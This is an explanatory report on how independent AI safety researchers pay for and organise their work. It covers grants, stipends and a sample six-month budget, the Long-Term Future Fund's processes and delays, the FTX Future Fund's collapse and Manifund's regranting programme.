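# How independent AI safety researchers are funded and supervised

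## What an independent AI safety researcher needs

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims nobody intended. AI companies and nonprofit institutes increasingly do this work, and universities do some of it. An independent researcher works on the same problems without an employer or university to fund and direct the work.

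Independent AI safety researchers could seek money from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-funded pool that closed in August 2026. It began making small grants in 2017, many of them to individuals. Mentoring programmes, paid fellowships and other kinds of grant developed over the same years, and each provides part of what an employer otherwise would.

### Who works this way, and why

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth (2021), writing as an independent researcher, says that independence means self-employment, with all its duties, and that in practice independent researchers usually write their own research agendas. Wentworth distinguishes them from people who are formally self-employed but follow a mentor's or an organisation's plan. This distinction is hard to maintain because the same person may spend three months under a mentor, work alone for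 six and then take a job, so a wider definition that includes both groups is more useful.

Many people do independent AI safety research for a short period between other roles. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, a post promoting the grant programme of the charity Manifund, describes how a donor's delegate paid for five weeks of one researcher's time so that he could work on AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Manifund chose a success as its example, and most people funded for five weeks will not go on to found an organisation like this.

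Others have not yet found their first job in the field. MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. In late 2024 one of the LTFF's managers wrote in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* that usually more than two-thirds of each MATS cohort applied to the fund. A grant let them do useful research and build a track record while they looked for a job.

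Other researchers work independently because no employer backs their idea. Wentworth argues that the field gains from people who aren't committed to an existing organisation's strategy, because nobody has yet settled how to frame the central problems. The LTFF manager adds that AI companies pay for a large share of technical safety research, and someone who hopes to work for one of them may hesitate to criticise it. In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company reviewed papers mostly for how they would look, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. The reason for working independently can also be practical. One researcher explains in the comments under Wentworth's post that he sought a grant in 2020 because he did not want to move to another city for a job.

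### Money, supervision and checking

An employer normally provides a salary, a manager and colleagues who review the results. An independent researcher has to find each of these separately and can easily mistake one for another.

Independent researchers need money for living costs, tax and compute, which is the paid computer time or model access that experiments need. A theorist may need almost no compute. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, a 2026 call for proposals, says that most projects that need compute rent it and that prices are rising. *I'm leaving AI alignment*, by a researcher who gave up after four years, says that funding is the main requirement because it makes all the others possible.

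Supervision means having someone help choose and steer the work. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes a newcomer's two months on an LTFF grant without it. The newcomer praised the freedom but found it hard to pick a topic, decide when to drop it, and know whether a day's work was enough. A desk in a shared office helped a great deal in the second month. Office neighbours provide company and quick feedback, but it isn't their job to tell a researcher when a project isn't working. A commenter under Wentworth's post argues that people who work alone take longer to produce anything good because research intuitions form slowly, and suggests finding a supervisor outside AI safety because the field has too few of its own.

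Checking means that someone else tests whether the result is right. A supervisor is badly placed to do this because they helped choose the question and the method. Academic fields rely on peer review, but the head of one safety organisation complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Many researchers publish their own work on preprint servers or on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The discussion there can be fast and detailed, but it may not happen at all. Wentworth warns that experienced researchers ignore most posts that do not look promising to them. An author who gets no response cannot tell whether readers found no errors, were not interested or never read the post.

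A grant doesn't check a researcher's work either, because evaluators judge the plan before there are any results to test. Wentworth guessed in the comments that evaluators would sensibly fund projects whose premises they thought were probably wrong, as long as there was a plausible case that the work was valuable, because money was then abundant. That may be a good way to spend money in an unsettled field, but it makes a funder's name on a paper very weak evidence that the paper is correct.

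Some funders supply more than money. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, offers a package of cash, compute credits and support from expert researchers, and lists independent researchers among its possible applicants. The expert support may amount to supervision, but someone outside the project would still have to test its results.

### Ways to pay for the work

Six sources of income come up again and again, and many people combine them.

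- Savings let a researcher start at once and answer to nobody, until they run out. One of Wentworth's readers had just given notice at work with about three years' worth.
- Part-time or contract work pays the rent and leaves the remaining hours for research. The commenter who would not move city kept an ordinary full-time industry job and did research as a hobby until he had a new income in hand, so he never had a gap, though he found the combination exhausting.
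- A grant is money that a funder gives for a described purpose and does not expect back. The applicant sends a plan and a budget, and the funder decides. Wentworth expected to make about $90,000 in 2021 and spent roughly a day on each application.
- A fellowship stipend is a living allowance, as distinct from a salary, that a fixed-term programme pays to the participants it selects. MATS pays $1,250 a week and adds $2,000 a week in compute, according to Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*.
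- A prize pays after the work, and only the winners.
- A doctoral place brings several years of stipend and a supervisor in return for a thesis. The average stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, by Transformer's comparison, and since the university pays for and directs the work, the student is no longer independent in the strict sense.

Another drawback of the doctoral route is that the thesis may not contribute to safety research. A seventh-year student commenting on Wentworth's post wrote that the first years of the degree had been good preparation, but that the thesis was very unlikely to be of any use for AI alignment, the branch of safety research that tries to make systems pursue the aims people intend. The student advised treating finishing as an open question.

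### A six-month budget

Published applications show what a small grant buys. In early 2026, Le posted *Career transition into AI control after postdoc* on Manifund's website, asking for $15,520 to spend six months establishing herself in a new branch of the field. She had already completed a doctorate, two postdoctoral posts and a year of safety research.

| Item | Per month | Six months |
|---|---|---|
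| Living costs, including tax | $1,800 | $10,800 |
| Compute | $500 | $3,000 |
| AI subscriptions | $120 | $720 |
| Conference travel | – | $1,000 |
| Insurance | none listed | – |
| Total | | $15,520 |

The living allowance is 2,500 Canadian dollars a month. Le puts her rent at C$950, utilities at C$200, and food and other fixed costs at about C$500, a total of C$1,650. Most of the difference is presumably tax, since she gives her tax bracket as around 30%. Taking 30% off the whole allowance would leave C$1,750 a month, C$100 more than her fixed costs, though the real tax bill may be lower because a bracket is the rate on the last dollar earned. After that deduction, she would have about $7,560 of the $15,520 total to live on over six months, slightly less than half, and about $430 of that would remain after fixed costs.

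That calculation assumes that she pays no tax on the money for compute, subscriptions and travel, which is not safe to assume everywhere. According to an answer in the forum thread *How do independent researchers get access to resources*, a person who receives a grant privately cannot deduct research expenses in some countries, and problems can also arise when the money arrives in one tax year and the conference falls in the next. If Le had to pay 30% on the full $15,520, she would owe $4,656. After tax and $4,720 of research costs, she would have $6,144 to live on, almost $1,000 less than her fixed costs for the six months.

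The budget also has no line for insurance. Someone who has to buy private health cover at an illustrative $300 a month would need another $1,800 over six months, four times what Le would have left in the better case.

Le's budget is lean. Her living allowance works out at $21,600 a year before tax, while the LTFF manager considered about $100,000 a year a typical stipend in 2024. She owns a server with one graphics processor and wanted the $500 to rent access to larger models. MATS allows its participants about seventeen times as much compute per month. Le was willing to accept far less than she asked for, and set her minimum at one month of living expenses.

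The table includes no money for supervision or checking. Le had regular collaborators, one of whom manages research at a fellowship programme, and she hoped other researchers would use her datasets, which would help show their value. She had found peer review at the mainstream AI conferences difficult for safety work. Collaboration, dataset use and peer review all depend on goodwill, which is common in the field but hard to budget for.

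### When the next decision comes late

A researcher on a six-month grant has to apply for the next one well before the six months are up. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, aims to review requests from individuals within six weeks. If it met that target, someone in Le's position would have to apply after four and a half months to hear before the money ran out. Some funders take longer. In a comment under *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, an applicant reported having sent two emails over four months without a reply, and the fund apologised for the delay and the missed messages. To allow for a four-month wait, a researcher on a six-month grant has to apply after two months, with little to show beyond the original plan.

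With C$100 left over each month, Le would have saved C$600 by the end, enough to cover her fixed costs for about eleven days. Over a four-month wait, those costs would come to C$6,600. Most people in this position have to cover the difference from savings or other work. The newcomer with the two-month LTFF grant applied elsewhere after the first month and was rejected. The newcomer then signed up with a food delivery service to pay the rent and planned to enter a research competition for the prize money.

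*Find funding fast*, another post from Manifund, points out that some funders take months to confirm a grant and others take days. A fast decision matters more to an individual than to an institute with reserves, but a longer grant helps even more. *Understanding Trust project update* reports funding obtained in 2025 for both that year and the next, which allowed the researcher to plan ahead.

### Why large foundations seldom make grants of this size

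Part of the difficulty is that $15,000 is a trivial sum for a large foundation. The LTFF manager wrote in 2024 that most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Karnofsky (2015) had explained the reasoning in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3*, when he was helping to build Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose scarcest resource was staff time. If each grant needs the same amount of investigation, making fewer, larger grants lets the same staff give away more money or look harder at each recipient. Even for a project with little track record, he had in mind grants of $100,000 to $250,000, enough for a small team to work for a year or two. An officer would have to assess between six and sixteen applications like Le's to give away the same amount.

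American law makes it somewhat harder for private foundations to fund individuals. A grant to an individual for travel, study or similar purposes is a taxable expenditure unless the foundation chooses recipients on an objective and nondiscriminatory basis, follows a procedure that the IRS approved in advance, and meets the other conditions in *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*. One approval also covers later grants, unless the programme changes materially. The rule may deter a foundation that has never funded individuals, but staff time better explains why a foundation that makes hundreds of grants a year would be reluctant to fund them.

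The main exception is Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which offers money to individuals at any career stage for independent study, time between jobs, graduate degrees and similar purposes. One recipient, Bryce Cai, got support for a three-to-six-month move into technical safety research and estimated that he would otherwise have lost several months. Recipients must report any other income during the grant, and the foundation may then change the amount, so a researcher cannot count on adding part-time earnings to the full grant. Applicants must also show how the money will help them enter or change a career, so the programme suits someone on the way to a job much better than someone who wants to pursue their own research agenda for years.

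Donors willing to pay an individual may be unable to do so directly. Many wealthy Americans give through a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money already set aside for charity, and most such accounts pay out only to established charities, not to a researcher working alone. Under fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity receives the donation and pays it out for a project that has no charity of its own. In *Why self fund your regranting* (2026), Manifund describes its version of this service. It gets the grant agreement signed, transfers the money and handles the paperwork, so the researcher does not have to look for a sponsor alone. Fiscal sponsorship saves the researcher from having to found a charity to receive a few months' living costs, but the researcher still has to find a donor, and still has nobody to direct the research or test its results.

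## The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2024

The LTFF removed most of these obstacles for people who needed funding for a few months. It pooled gifts from many donors, it was part of a charity that could pay individuals, and its managers made grants as small as $1,571. But the managers gave grantees little besides money, and from 2022 they struggled to deliver the money on time.

### From established organisations to individuals

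The LTFF was one of the four funds of EA Funds, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The other three funds were for donors who cared most about poverty, farm animals or the movement itself. The LTFF was for donors worried about catastrophes that could damage the whole future of civilisation, which in practice mostly meant AI. A commenter who added up the grants in 2020 found that AI projects had received more than half of the money, about nineteen times as much as work on pandemics.

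Nick Beckstead ran the fund's first two grant rounds and gave mostly to established organisations, with little public explanation. By November 2018 a new team had taken over, including Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong. The new managers made more grants, took bigger risks and published their reasons at length. In April 2019 the fund gave Nikhil Kunapuli $30,000 to study how AI systems can explore safely and cope with conditions unlike those in their training (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). The same round included $50,000 for Ought, a nonprofit, partly to make it less dependent on its two main funders.

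Readers could now criticize the fund's reasoning, and some did so scathingly. Jonas Vollmer, who later ran EA Funds, agreed in 2020 that some of the April 2019 grants had been poor but would not say which. When one critic demanded a more thorough review process, a member of the grant board replied that anonymous review of 100 applications would take another 250 to 500 hours. The five board members had already spent about 80 hours on the round.

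In the November 2020 round, all but one of the grants went to individuals. A donor asked why in a question session that the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) held that December, and Habryka answered that without the LTFF there would be a large gap in funding. Open Philanthropy rarely made a grant below about $300,000, and many other donors avoided individuals because such gifts were not tax-deductible. The Centre for Effective Altruism had set up a way to pay individuals that kept donors' gifts deductible. The fund's managers also knew many people in the field and could quickly collect references on a newcomer, but they had less practice at judging organisations. Habryka thought the work suited people on their own or in tiny teams, much as academic funders spread money over many scholars who each try something different.

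Adam Gleave, another manager and an AI researcher, saw the grants more as a bridge to a job. He estimated that most safety organisations could grow by only 10% to 30% a year while mentoring new staff properly, so some good people could not find a position for several years. Employers also avoid risky hires, because dismissing people hurts morale. A grant let someone build a portfolio first, with the fund taking the risk instead of an employer. But Gleave thought it was hard to do great work alone, and before paying for long-term independence he wanted a convincing case that no organisation would suit the applicant. A commenter objected that the founders of the existing safety organisations had no AI safety mentors either. This is a fair point, but it considers only people who succeeded. Some of Gleave's fellow managers worried more about bad incentives inside academia and established institutions,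 and were more willing to fund people to work outside them.

Most grants covered a career change or a single project, so the managers did not expect to renew them. They would renew a grant if the work went well, but they set a higher bar the second time because they would have seen some results by then. They had no system for helping grantees find their next funder. Gleave wondered about copying the "demo days" at which start-ups pitch to investors, but doubted there were enough funders to make it worthwhile.

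### From the form to the payment

Applicants filled in a fairly light form, and the managers first rejected applications that were out of scope or clearly too weak. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, in *April 2023*, reported that over sixteen months the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50.0% of those that passed this first screening. This implies that about a quarter were rejected at the first screening, compared with about 40% in some earlier rounds.

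The chair assigned each remaining application to one manager, whom the fund called the principal investigator. This manager read the application closely, looked at earlier work, often interviewed the applicant and asked for references.

References mattered most when the manager could not judge the research. Habryka backed $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, half of her stipend for two years, to continue her mathematical work on AI alignment. He had engaged with relatively little of it and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply, so he relied on people who recommended her and on her contributions to other discussions. He disagreed with the direction of research by Alexander Turner, whom the fund had paid several times since 2020, but recommended another $220,000 for a year because Turner had produced more insight than he had expected from that approach.

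The managers seldom put a grant's expected benefit into figures. One of them guessed in 2023 that they made an explicit rough estimate for 5% to 20% of grants. Another had made such estimates for whole classes of grant, including those to independent researchers, and then mostly applied rules of thumb to individual cases. In a separate reply, a manager described comparing an application with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making, more often than making an explicit estimate. For example, if the breakeven grant were $30,000 for a recent graduate and an experienced researcher asked for $90,000, the manager would ask whether funding three more such graduates would do more good than funding the researcher. This is much quicker than estimating each benefit from scratch, but it depends entirely on the manager's sense of how much good a breakeven grant does.

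The principal investigator then scored the application from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no effect, and other managers could add their own scores. The Long-Term Future Fund told donors in 2023 that it made a grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold had been between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and was 2.9 by then. Averaging allows one manager's high score to carry a grant that the others like only moderately. For example, scores of 5, 2 and 1 average about 2.7, which passes a threshold of 2.5 but not 2.9. By 2023, a single manager assessed most applications and the chair checked the result, so there were often few scores to average.

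After the vote, the chair and outside advisers reviewed the evaluation, and the applicant heard the decision, which was subject to a legal review. Payment could take longer. When the managers published their write-ups, the charity had not yet paid several of the grants they had approved, including Turner's $220,000.

The managers commonly offered stipends of about 70% of what they thought the person would earn in industry, so someone who could earn $150,000 would get $105,000. Habryka worried that if stipends were too low, talented people would go into industry, and that if they were too high, they would attract people who hoped to get away without much visible progress, since grantees are supervised less than employees. He also thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. When a reader asked why the fund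 did not match academic pay instead, another commenter answered that professors are also rewarded with prestige and tenure, while the LTFF could offer only money. A third reader, whose organisation treats patients in rural Uganda, noted that it could see more than 50,000 people for $100,000, the cost of six months of one person's AI safety work. He still welcomed the write-ups because they made the field less opaque.

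After the charity paid, nobody at the fund directed a grantee's research from week to week, but grantees had to submit progress reports on how they had spent the money. Managers looked closely at the work only if the grantee applied for a renewal, because the grants were too small to justify more. They also did not write formal forecasts of what a grant would achieve. Habryka had tried this for his own work on LessWrong and found that a useful set of forecasts took at least five to ten hours to create, a lot of time for a $20,000 grant.

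### Rolling applications and the grants of July 2021

Asya Bergal joined the fund as a manager in June 2020 and became chair in February 2021. She replaced its three application rounds a year with rolling applications. She believed this brought in good projects that other funders never saw, because those funders had deadlines or narrower criteria.

In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced the change along with that month's grants, which totalled $982,469 for 18 grantees. The average was about $54,600, but the median, a better guide to what an applicant could expect, was only about $27,700. The three largest grants made up 54% of the money and went to a forecasting tournament, a new nonprofit for AI governance and a visiting scholar at a university research centre.

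Alex Flint received $80,000 to continue about a year of independent research into optimisation, knowledge and agency. Flint tried to identify assumptions that AI researchers make without noticing. Habryka considered the work among the best that independent researchers had produced. He argued that the field's central problems were still badly specified, that researchers might replace them with easier ones that win prestige faster, and that clarifying the problems makes this harder to do.

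Joe Collman's $35,000 grant was his third from the fund. He studied amplification, a family of proposals for helping people oversee AI systems on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. He had found a new problem in a related proposal, in which AI systems debate each other before a human judge. Gleave thought this valuable but was uneasy that several years of funding had produced little tangible output. He could not fully assess Collman's newest idea because it had no detailed write-up yet. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt, since high-risk research may show no results for a while, but warned that concrete output would matter more at any future renewal.

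Aryeh Englander asked for $100,000 to replace the income he would lose by going half-time at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory while he took a doctorate in AI. Evan Hubinger, who assessed the application, called it quite marginal and listed reasons it might be a bad idea, such as the lost work at the laboratory and a degree from a university with little name recognition. He approved it because Englander needed a doctorate to lead an AI safety project at the laboratory, and Hubinger wanted its leader to understand the subject.

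Some grantees had supervisors, but the fund did not provide them. James Bernardi got $28,320 for eight months of technical work with a doctoral candidate at Oxford, whose previous collaborator had left the project. Hubinger did not question the candidate's choice of replacement.

According to the same report, grantees could now opt out of public write-ups. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees did so, with grants totalling $1.41 million. Bergal accepted that outsiders learned less as a result. She had let the detailed reports lapse because the managers were overwhelmed with applications, and she had always cared more about making more good grants than about contributing to public knowledge. A manager sympathised with people early in their careers who did not want a small grant to tie them publicly to effective altruism. A commenter accepted this for junior researchers but wanted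 less secrecy for anyone paid at a rate of around $200,000 a year, which seems a sensible distinction.

### What became of the 2018 and 2019 grants

In 2021, Nuño Sempere tried to find out what the fund's earlier grants had achieved in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He started with the 28 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He excluded five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and sorted the other 23 by outcome.

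| Outcome | Grants | Funding | Share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | |

He searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and used what he found to judge whether they had done what the fund paid for or, if the plan had changed, something of similar value. He mostly did not contact the grantees, partly to save time and partly to see how much an outsider could discover.

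Sempere published only two of the assessments, and neither concerned a researcher. Robert Miles had received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere estimated the cost at about seven cents a view, though his own figures give closer to eight. He rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its real value depended on whether the viewers became researchers or donors, which view counts do not measure. Vyacheslav Matyuhin had received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. In this case Sempere wrote to the grantee, and relied on his account that the money had kept the centre going until it could support itself. He rated that grant as successful as expected.

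Sempere put the overall success rate at 30% to 40%, which he found intuitively disappointing, though perhaps right for a fund that takes risks. The table gives a higher rate, with 11 of the 23 grants (48%) doing at least as well as expected. His range fits if the five grants he left out are counted in the total, which gives 11 of 28 grants (39%) and 33% of the money. Excluding both those five and the six grants with very little information gives 11 of 17, or 65%. With so few grants, the success rate depends heavily on which ones are counted.

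The six unknowns are the most serious limitation, since they received more money than any other group. Sempere at first suspected that grantees with no online trace had failed. He followed up on some of them and learned that several had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard to evaluate. An internet search can't distinguish these grantees from those who produced nothing. He also lacked any information the managers had learned in private.

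One reader of the table thought so many successes meant that the fund was taking too little risk. Another pointed out that there were six surprising successes and six disappointments, which suggests that the managers' expectations were about right. A third observed that the table was consistent with a single grant producing 99% of the benefit, because Sempere had counted grants without estimating how much good each had done. That objection is hard to answer, because a funder who pays for many long shots hopes for one enormous success, and a count of successes and failures would not reveal it.

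In answer to questions, Sempere said that individuals had done better than organisations, though there were few organisations to compare, and that most people with a definite research direction had visibly done well. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for also seemed to do much better. He shared the individual assessments only with some of the fund's managers, because a wrong one could hurt someone who had taken an honest risk.

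Only one of the grants Sempere reviewed went to a newcomer who wanted a few months to learn the field, so the review provides little evidence about the many such people who applied later. In 2023 a commenter asked what share of them were doing useful work several years on. A manager replied that informal checks looked encouraging, but that the fund had nothing public yet and was looking for outside evaluators to reduce bias.

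### Too many applications for a part-time team

The fund received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023. Its managers made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. Those 263 grants were worth about $9.1 million, an average of $34,600 each.

The fund's team barely grew to match its workload. Most managers worked three to ten hours a week for the fund alongside their main jobs, and Caleb Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds. Habryka estimated the fund's capacity in 2023 at about one and a half full-time jobs. At 40 hours a week per job, that comes to less than three hours for each application, including interviews, references and the chair's review.

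When Bergal announced in 2023 that she would step down, she wrote that the part-time managers, herself included, had no formal boss and could not reliably keep to hours or deadlines. The rolling applications she had introduced made this worse, because managers now had deadlines all year instead of a busy period they could set aside for each round. Experienced managers kept leaving to concentrate on their main work, and checking each newcomer's evaluations took more of her time. The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been large donors, then sent more applicants to the fund just as money grew scarce. She wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum", where managers argued about grants together, to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

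Applicants mostly noticed the delays. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the median reply took 29 days, but Bergal put the average over all applications at 54 days. A few people waited a very long time, and applicants could not know in advance whether they would be among them. Bergal apologised and changed the application form to warn people with urgent requests that they might not hear back by their deadline and should also apply elsewhere.

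The managers took public questions about the fund in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023). A commenter called Ryan pointed out that the fund still promised on its website to decide within eight weeks, and typically within four. He wrote that it was missing these deadlines, and that applicants might have to send several emails and wait more weeks to learn what was going on. He argued that if the managers could not get such basics right, donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere.

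Linchuan Zhang, a manager who had just begun working for the fund almost full-time, called the criticism very fair. He suggested that donors might consider Manifund, which he thought was faster. Parikh disagreed. He had heard similar complaints about every other established funder in the field, and the LTFF had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in sixteen months with mostly part-time staff. Another manager blamed a fivefold rise in volume. One reader accepted this explanation, but another objected that it might excuse a couple of bad months, whereas the strain had lasted between eight months and two years, long enough for the managers to adapt, for instance by automating deadline reminders. The managers already had automatic reminders, but Zhang said that once someone has ignored one deadline, the next becomes easier to ignore.

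A commenter who had raised funds for ordinary charities thought that 80% of institutional funders took longer than two months. That supports Parikh, though few independent researchers can wait as long as a charity can. The false promise on the website did separate harm, because people plan around the dates they are given. Zhang and Parikh did agree that the fund should have set more accurate expectations.

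The person who was closing AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers to the field, wrote that their experience with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision. The LTFF had given the organisation $25,000 in 2021. A volunteer organiser asked the managers to offer part of the money when they could not afford all of it, arguing that even 30% was better than a rejection. Parikh replied that the managers did adjust budgets, but worried that applicants would feel unable to turn down a bad deal from a funder with so much power over them.

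A former manager wrote that fund managers had a fair amount of power but very little time, training or guidance, and that the money moved mainly within existing social circles. Partly because of these concerns, she did not return to the fund after a break. She recommended full-time managers and a wider search for them.

### Less money and a break with Open Philanthropy

On 3 July 2023 the LTFF had $992,871 in reserve, about one month's spending at its recent rate. Its managers had already raised the funding threshold at the end of 2022, to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year. Now they also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that still met it.

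To show donors what their money would buy, Zhang and Parikh invented grant applications based on real ones and sorted them by how much the fund would need to raise in six months to pay for them. If the fund raised only $100,000, it would still give $55,000 to a highly recommended theorist in a cheap city for a year of independent research. At $1 million, it could also give a physics doctoral student $7,500 to spend four months moving into AI safety. At about $5 million, it could give a recent graduate $75,000 to work with a senior researcher for nine months. It would need to raise $7.5 million before giving another $85,000 to a computer scientist whom it had already paid to retrain, without much result. The 2023 threshold was between the $1 million and $5 million levels, so people with promise but no record yet were the most exposed to a bad year.

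Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022 and paid the whole operating budget of EA Funds. The two organisations also shared people. Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, two months after becoming chair of the LTFF. Her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and met Parikh regularly to advise him.

This was awkward for a fund valued mainly for supporting people whom others would not. Parikh recalled conversations with managers who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's opinion more weight than he thought necessary, and more than Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker gave it. An independent researcher with an unfashionable idea gains little from a second funder that defers to the first. The two organisations also hoped that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy in public if they could apply elsewhere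 for funding.

In 2023 the LTFF and Open Philanthropy agreed to separate. Bergal would step down by October, and Parikh would report to a board member who did not work at Open Philanthropy. Instead of making a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy would add $2 to every $1 that other donors gave the LTFF over six months, up to $3.5 million. Zabel said the match was meant to give more weight to the judgement of donors outside Open Philanthropy and was not a strong endorsement.

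Parikh expected donors to give about $120,000 a month, which the match would turn into $360,000. He believed the fund could spend $1 million a month well, so it would be $640,000 short each month. In fact, donors used up the whole match by 21 December 2023, so they gave at least $1.75 million in less than five months, roughly three times the expected rate. But because the match was two-for-one, Open Philanthropy provided two-thirds of the matched money, a larger share than in 2022. The arrangement gave other donors more say over how much the fund received, but did not yet make it financially independent.

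Independent researchers could not easily apply to Open Philanthropy instead. A grantmaker there said in September 2023 that the organization had no open applications for direct AI safety research, though it still funded some people it found by other means. Only one person worked full-time on its technical safety grants at the time.

The fund's results for the following year appear in Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, in *May 2023 to March 2024*. By then Parikh was chair.

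| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 16 months | 11 months |
| Paid out | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Accepted, of all applications | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Accepted, after first rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

Monthly spending fell by more than a third, to about half of what Parikh had thought the fund could use. The average grant hardly changed, so the managers saved money by funding fewer people. The acceptance rate had been even lower in 2020, when the fund made 34 grants from 211 applications, but the managers reported in 2023 that the number and quality of applications were unusually high. Someone they turned down that autumn might well have received a grant for the same proposal in early 2022.

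## Manifund from 2023: grant budgets for individual experts

Researchers who applied to the LTFF waited while its managers voted on their applications. In regranting, a funder instead gives a budget to a chosen expert, called a regrantor, who alone decides which grants to recommend. Manifund has run a regranting programme since 2023. It copied the method from the FTX Future Fund, which had far more money and lasted less than nine months.

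### The Future Fund's experiment

The Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business and aimed to spend up to $1 billion that year (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). Its staff included Nick Beckstead, formerly of the LTFF.

The fund described its method in *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program*. The first 21 regrantors received budgets, typically of $250,000 to a few million dollars, and had about six months to spend them. Staff checked each recommendation only for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity law. The regrantors found the projects, talked to the recipients and judged the work. The fund paid them according to the quality and volume of their grants, and did not publish their names.

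By mid-June 2022, more than 100 regrantors had budgets, and they had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, as Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. Most of the money went to a few large projects, but 110 of the grants were below $50,000 and totaled about $2 million. The researcher Thomas Kwa got $37,500 for work on AI safety, and more than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research or study.

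The fund usually approved a recommendation within 72 hours. Its staff spent less than half as much time per dollar on regranting as on their open call, in which they had funded 69 of more than 1,700 applications. They thought they would not have heard of most of the projects without the regrantors. But more than half of the regrantors had made no grants. The staff planned to review the quality of the grants systematically in October.

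### Grantees after the collapse

FTX failed in November 2022. *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency* reports that its author, who was still owed a grant, learned on 9 November that the Future Fund had stopped paying. The fund's staff resigned soon afterwards. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation statement that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants.

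People who had already received grants had to consider whether to return them, because FTX's customers had lost their savings and a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover money it gave away. In the forum thread *Under what conditions should FTX grantees voluntarily return their grants?*, one grantee thought returning the money would be very good in principle, but was using it to pay rent and had no other job. Another commenter argued that people doing valuable work should keep the money unless the law required them to return it. Five months after the collapse, Howcroft found that some researchers lacked the funds they had expected, others were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, and a Cambridge student had dropped out.

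Open Philanthropy's call, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, invited affected grantees to apply for help, along with people who had expected money from a Future Fund grantee that planned to pass some of it on. Regranting had spread the decisions among more than a hundred people, but all the money came from one business, so a regrantor's good judgement did not protect the people they had chosen.

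### How a regrant works

Manifund's founders had received a Future Fund regrant. Their company, Manifold Markets, runs a website where people bet play money on future events, and the fund had invested $1 million in it. In 2023 Manifund, the company's sister charity, launched a regranting programme with about $2 million, of which an anonymous donor gave $1.5 million. Fourteen regrantors received budgets of between $50,000 and $400,000 each. The donor nominated those with the largest budgets, and Manifund's team picked those with the smallest. Unlike the Future Fund's regrantors, Manifund's were unpaid, and Manifund published their names and every grant they made.

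A regrant has four steps:

1. The researcher posts a page on Manifund's website that describes the project and how much money it needs. Anyone can read it. A regrantor may also approach the researcher first, and Manifund expected most grants to start with a conversation between the two.
2. A regrantor recommends an amount and explains the choice in writing, also in public.
3. Manifund checks that the grant is legitimate, legal and within its charitable mission. This check is much narrower than the LTFF's review by the chair and outside advisers, because Manifund leaves the judgement of the research to the regrantor.
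4. Manifund credits the money to the researcher's account on the site, and the researcher withdraws it.

In 2023 Manifund expected the whole process to take less than two weeks after the first conversation. By 2025 it could, when necessary, get money into a bank account within a week of the recommendation. LTFF applicants had typically waited longer than that just for a reply.

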